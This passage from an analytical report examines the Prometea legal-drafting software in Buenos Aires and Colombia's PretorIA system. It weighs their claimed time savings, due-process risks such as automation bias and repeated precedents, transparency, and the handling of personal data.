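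That title claims that Prometea automates about half of the office's ordinary workload, and the Atlas repeats the claim. Corvalán and Palumbo themselves counted only 32% of the office's activities as fully automatable, and 56% as fully or partly automatable. Neither percentage measures workload, because an activity that takes five minutes a week counts as much as one that takes all day.

According to Böhmer and colleagues, the OECD concluded in its 2025 report on AI in government that the evidence on AI in justice is still fragmentary and comes mostly from pilot projects. Some of those projects reduced processing times, but the OECD considers the evidence too limited to draw general conclusions about the quality of justice.

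### The turn to ChatGPT

The time savings don't account for the retraining that Prometea needed for each new category of case, which may help explain why its developers turned to generative tools in 2024. Böhmer and colleagues write that this retraining requirement raised doubts about whether the system could grow. A program that saves an hour per opinion is worth weeks of preparation if thousands of similar cases follow, but not if only a few dozen do. A general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT can draft a new type of document from written instructions and examples, with much less preparation.

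Since May 2024 the office has used ChatGPT in some wage claims by public employees to analyse the documents, suggest a preliminary classification and write a draft. The office reported that it had used the tool for 20 rulings (presumably legal opinions) and that drafting time fell from an hour to about ten minutes. Böhmer and colleagues take these figures from Mendizabal's article. Like the earlier figures, they come from the office and have no control group. If the figures are right, the office saved about 17 hours across the 20 documents.

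The starting time of an hour is surprising. Bonuses for public employees were among Prometea's original subjects, and by 2024 the software had been available to the office for seven years. If Prometea had cut drafting time in such cases to 20 minutes or less, switching to ChatGPT should have saved much less time. Perhaps Prometea did not cover this kind of wage claim, staff had stopped using it for these cases, or the office compared ChatGPT with work done entirely by hand.

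Prometea does not seem to have been abandoned. The Blavatnik School of Government described it as in use in 2025, and the Prosecutor's Office still describes it in the present tense in its 2024 annual report, revised in September 2025. Both are weak evidence of regular use, since institutions often reuse project descriptions from year to year. In April 2026, Böhmer and colleagues described Prometea as being gradually replaced for certain legal tasks, which means it could still be used for others.

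The office is also buying newer technology. The June 2026 tender has a budget of 180 million pesos for a platform to run AI models, starting with a chatbot that will sort citizens' complaints. Sorting complaints is different work from drafting opinions, so the tender does not show that Prometea is being retired. The office says it intends to measure the chatbot's results before adding other uses.

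## Does Prometea threaten due process?

Prometea poses some risk to due process, mainly because officials at the Prosecutor's Office might sign its drafts without enough scrutiny and because the people affected may not know that the office used it. Due process means, roughly, that someone considers a person's particular case, lets them respond and gives reasons for the result. The risk is smaller than it would be if Prometea decided cases, because a court still rules after the office gives its opinion.

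Some criticism does not fit Prometea. Two press articles compared it with COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, according to *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021), a study by the Colombian research centre Dejusticia for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. Prometea compares documents rather than scoring people, so bias in COMPAS is weak evidence about Prometea. The study adds that the office's criminal branch used Prometea without its prediction function.

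### Do officials really check the drafts?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. According to Saavedra and Upegui, a prosecutor who agrees with Prometea's draft need only sign it and send it to the court. If the last fifty drafts were fine, a busy lawyer has little reason to study the next one closely, so a rare mistake can easily get through. Judges raise the same worry about AI in general. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026), in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association, warn that technical help can turn into delegated judgment without anyone noticing.

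The developers reply that a person checks each prediction and that the court decides. There is some evidence that people do check. In the 149 housing reports that the OECD/CAF survey mentions, prosecutors departed from Prometea's proposal about 15 times. But that count leaves out any wrong proposals they accepted. The office could test for this by adding deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and counting how many the lawyers catch.

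The time savings give some reason to doubt how thoroughly lawyers review the drafts. About 22 minutes per opinion is enough to read a draft carefully, but probably not to reread a long file. A lawyer who reads only the draft can see whether it makes sense but not whether it fits the facts. The court is a second safeguard, though a weaker one if its judges also rely on the office's work. The judges approved all 33 early drafts, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the judges checked them only lightly.

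Corvalán's own description also limits the reply. He says Prometea can do some tasks in "full automation", producing a document "without any human intervention", so a person cannot be checking every output. He probably means routine documents such as notifications, since he says that people check the predictions, but a notice with the wrong date could still make someone miss a deadline. He also writes that autonomous decisions by the system "cannot be the rule", which leaves room for exceptions. A public list of the documents that go out unchecked would resolve most of this uncertainty.

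The developers went further in Colombia, where in 2020 they built two pilots that drafted judgments for the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. *Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial en las Altas Cortes de Colombia* (Sierra Cadena, 2024) reports that in one pilot a person without experience completed a model judgment in eight and a half minutes on average. Sierra Cadena, who helped to run the project, counts this as a success. The result suggests that the tool was easy to use, but someone without experience may fill in a template correctly without noticing that it is the wrong one for the case. The court did not take the pilots further, which Sierra Cadena blames on a lack of money and the reluctance of other judges.

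#### What courts now require

Courts have begun to set limits on AI in judgments, although the rulings concern chatbots, which work very differently from Prometea. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case about an autistic child's medical costs in which the judge had used ChatGPT. The Court found no breach of due process because the judge had used the tool only after reaching a decision. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Novedades en lineamientos de IA y el tratamiento de datos* (2024), the ruling allows judges to use such tools to manage documents or condense long texts, but not to replace their own reasoning about facts and evidence. In Argentina, an appeals court in Esquel, in Chubut province, annulled a criminal conviction in October 2025 after finding a chatbot's reply left in the ruling.

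Neither ruling applies directly to a prosecutor's advisory opinion, but the Colombian reasoning is still a useful test because the order of events mattered. The judge decided before consulting the machine, whereas Prometea proposes an outcome when the lawyer may not yet have formed a view. The office could reduce the risk by asking lawyers to record their own answer, even in one line, before they see the proposal.

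### Does it repeat old mistakes?

Because Prometea reuses the solution from an earlier, similar case, it can repeat a wrong or contested answer faster than any lawyer could.

Housing law in Buenos Aires shows how this could happen. In *Q. C., S. Y.* (2012), a homeless woman with a severely disabled son appealed to Argentina's Supreme Court after the City's high court had ruled under its own, more restrictive case law. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling and ordered the City to provide accommodation suited to the boy's condition. The case predates Prometea, but a program built on the high court's earlier rulings would probably have kept proposing the restrictive answer until someone retrained it.

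A program that compares texts can also miss a decisive fact, such as a child's disability, when a long judgment mentions it in only one sentence. The problem could grow over time if the office adds opinions drafted with Prometea to the database. Corvalán writes that predictions improve as the number of past cases rises, but the program's own earlier answers would make a doubtful solution look better established than it is.

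The developers reply that similar cases should receive the same treatment, and sooner. Corvalán argues that comparing each case with earlier ones improves both equality and efficiency. This is a strong reply, since two families in the same position should not get different answers because different lawyers handled their files. The lawyers also copied old opinions before Prometea existed, so the software did not introduce the repetition. But equal treatment requires that the cases be alike, and speed does not help a family refused on the basis of the wrong precedent.

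The seriousness of the risk depends on how the office runs the system. It needs to withdraw old models as soon as the case law changes, and the program's questions need to cover facts, such as disability, that can distinguish a case from similar ones. Böhmer and colleagues, writing about AI in courts generally, attribute much of the bias to weak management, such as a lack of testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. They warn that poor implementation can entrench existing inequalities and make them harder to see. If managed well, Prometea could even help, because grouping similar cases makes it easier to spot families the office has treated differently.

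### Who can see how it works?

Corvalán's claim that Prometea has no "black boxes", only traceable steps, is believable because the system is built largely on keywords and rules. In the traffic-accident version, users can open an explanation of how the developers trained the system. The program also shows the main patterns behind each result, for example that the victim's fault broke the causal link.

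But this explanation goes to the official, who needs a username and password to see it. A family with a housing claim would see only the finished opinion. Corvalán does not say whether the office tells the parties that it used Prometea, or whether it has published the code, the housing test data or its contract with ZTZ.

The best defence of Prometea is that the opinion itself contains reasons, which the parties can dispute. Lawyers do not normally disclose which old file they used as a model, and a bad argument is equally bad whoever drafted it. This defence works when the draft sets out its reasons fully, but less well when the mistake is in the comparison with an earlier case, because a family cannot point out that its situation differs if it does not know which case was used. Adding one sentence to the opinion that names the software and the matched case would fix this with almost no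 effort.

The public needs different information, such as error rates by type of case and the rules that lead to each outcome. One objection to publishing the keywords is that lawyers could word their claims to trigger a favourable result. That would be fairly hard with Prometea's housing predictions, since the program reads the lower courts' judgments, which the parties do not write. Böhmer and colleagues report weaknesses in how Argentine courts publish and track their documents, so outsiders may also struggle to reconstruct the system's behaviour from court records.

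### Where do the personal data go?

Housing files can contain details of a family's health, income and children. Corvalán writes in a footnote that Prometea's software and data are kept on a single server outside the organisation that uses it. Staff reach the traffic-accident version through a commercial web address. Corvalán presents the external server as a feature of the software's design and does not discuss privacy, who runs the server or who can read the files.

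Saavedra and Upegui instead say that Prometea's databases are stored in "a blockchain structure". A blockchain is a shared record, copied across many computers, that is very hard to alter. Both accounts could be true if the documents are on the server and the blockchain holds only a coded fingerprint of each one, which can be used to check whether the document has been changed. Storing the documents themselves on a blockchain would be much worse for privacy, because they would be difficult to correct or delete.

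Outside hosting is common and may be safer than using an office's own computers. The risk is an unclear contract, especially since a private company played a large part in building the system. The office should be able to show who has access to the data, whether the supplier may reuse it and what happens to it when the contract ends.

A purpose-built system may still protect data better than free AI tools. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026) reports surveys of Colombian judicial staff in which 79% to 85% used free versions of AI tools, which raised concerns about confidentiality.

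### PretorIA, the Colombian version

Colombia's Constitutional Court was more cautious with PretorIA, a system that IALAB developed after testing Prometea there. The Court wanted help with the *tutela*, a fast procedure that anyone can use to protect their fundamental rights. Every tutela decision goes to the Court, which chooses a few for review. According to Saavedra and Upegui, the Court received 620,242 files in 2019 and issued 404 tutela rulings. Two justices select the cases each month, largely at their own discretion, and law students prepare summaries for them.

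#### From 96 days to 2 minutes

Corvalán writes that Prometea cut the time for selecting urgent cases at the Court from 96 days to 2 minutes. Saavedra and Upegui trace these figures to a trial that ran from November 2018 to January 2019. IALAB reported that the program read 2,016 decisions and suggested 32 priority cases in under two minutes, and that a person would have needed 96 working days.

The estimate of 96 days for a person is reasonable, since it works out to 21 decisions a day, or about 23 minutes each. But it describes one person reading a test batch smaller than the 2,700 cases that Corvalán says arrive each day. The Court's own selection process did not go from 96 days to 2 minutes. IALAB reported only the program's speed and did not say whether the justices would have chosen the same 32 cases.

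The two-minute figure also leaves out preparation time. For the later system, Sierra Cadena quotes Corvalán as saying that the team spent more than 40 days defining the selection criteria, and that reading and double-checking each decision took 36 minutes on average. If the team did this for all 2,500 decisions in its sample, the work would have taken one person about 190 working days. That is reasonable for a court that receives over 600,000 files a year, but it makes the two-minute figure less impressive.

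#### What the Court received

PretorIA, the system the Court prepared to use, was much more limited than the trial version. Saavedra and Upegui found that it labels decisions by categories the Court defined, lets staff search by those labels and produces statistics. It does not predict outcomes or suggest which cases to select. As of December 2020, it was not yet in operation, and the Court planned to launch it in 2021.

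Accounts differ on whether PretorIA learns from data. Sierra Cadena says it uses supervised machine learning, while Saavedra and Upegui say that people wrote its rules. Saavedra and Upegui's account is more convincing for the 2020 version, because they interviewed the Court's technical team, and IALAB trained that team in text patterns and how to build classification rules. In its publicity, IALAB nevertheless described PretorIA as machine learning and credited it with the trial's results, including the 32 suggested cases.

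Sierra Cadena reports that reliability fell from 92% in the pilot to 80% in the implementation phase, when the system had to recognise more complex criteria such as extreme poverty. He does not define reliability, but if 80% means that one label in five was wrong, a search for children in extreme poverty could miss some of the most urgent cases.

A case with a missing label can still be selected. Citizens can ask the Court to select it, and the Ombudsman and some other officials can ask the Court to reconsider a refusal. Nobody has a right to selection, and the parties have already had a ruling and the chance to appeal. Saavedra and Upegui, who assessed the design before launch, therefore found no tangible risk to individual rights in PretorIA's planned functions. They called for monitoring once the Court began to use it.

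Their favourable finding does not apply to Prometea, because the Court had dropped prediction from PretorIA, and prediction prompted most of the concerns about the Argentine system. Böhmer and colleagues report that the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, in its guidance, considers tools that organise documents the least risky use of AI in courts because they do not intervene in legal reasoning. That description fits PretorIA but not a program that proposes the outcome of a housing case.

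#### A problem of publicity

Saavedra and Upegui are more critical of how the project's promoters presented it. Universidad del Rosario, the Colombian partner, sent an invitation promising "the first artificial intelligence system for justice" at the Court when there had only been a trial. Academics and civil society groups reasonably asked how the Court had chosen the system, and in July 2019 some of them held a workshop at the Court to find out more.

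The Court took more steps than Corvalán reports for Buenos Aires. It kept the databases in-house, formed a team of four specialists to take over the system and demonstrated it publicly. It also promised to publish the code and manuals, but by late 2020 it had not done so because, it said, the supplier had not delivered the code.

Sierra Cadena calls PretorIA a "white box" that people can audit and explain. But the magazine of his own university, Universidad del Rosario, says the decisions happen in a "dark box" where one cannot see the whole process, and calls for strict oversight. Both descriptions can be true if the Court's engineers can inspect the rules and the public cannot.

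PretorIA appears to be in use, since the University of Oxford's AI Justice Atlas describes it as a search engine that helps the Court find important cases. Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026) reports that 5,600 tutelas arrive each day and that the Court's president expects to need until 2028 to catch up. The daily number has more than doubled since 2019, when it was about 2,400, according to Universidad del Rosario. The backlog therefore does not prove that PretorIA failed, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that software reduced the selection of urgent cases to two minutes.
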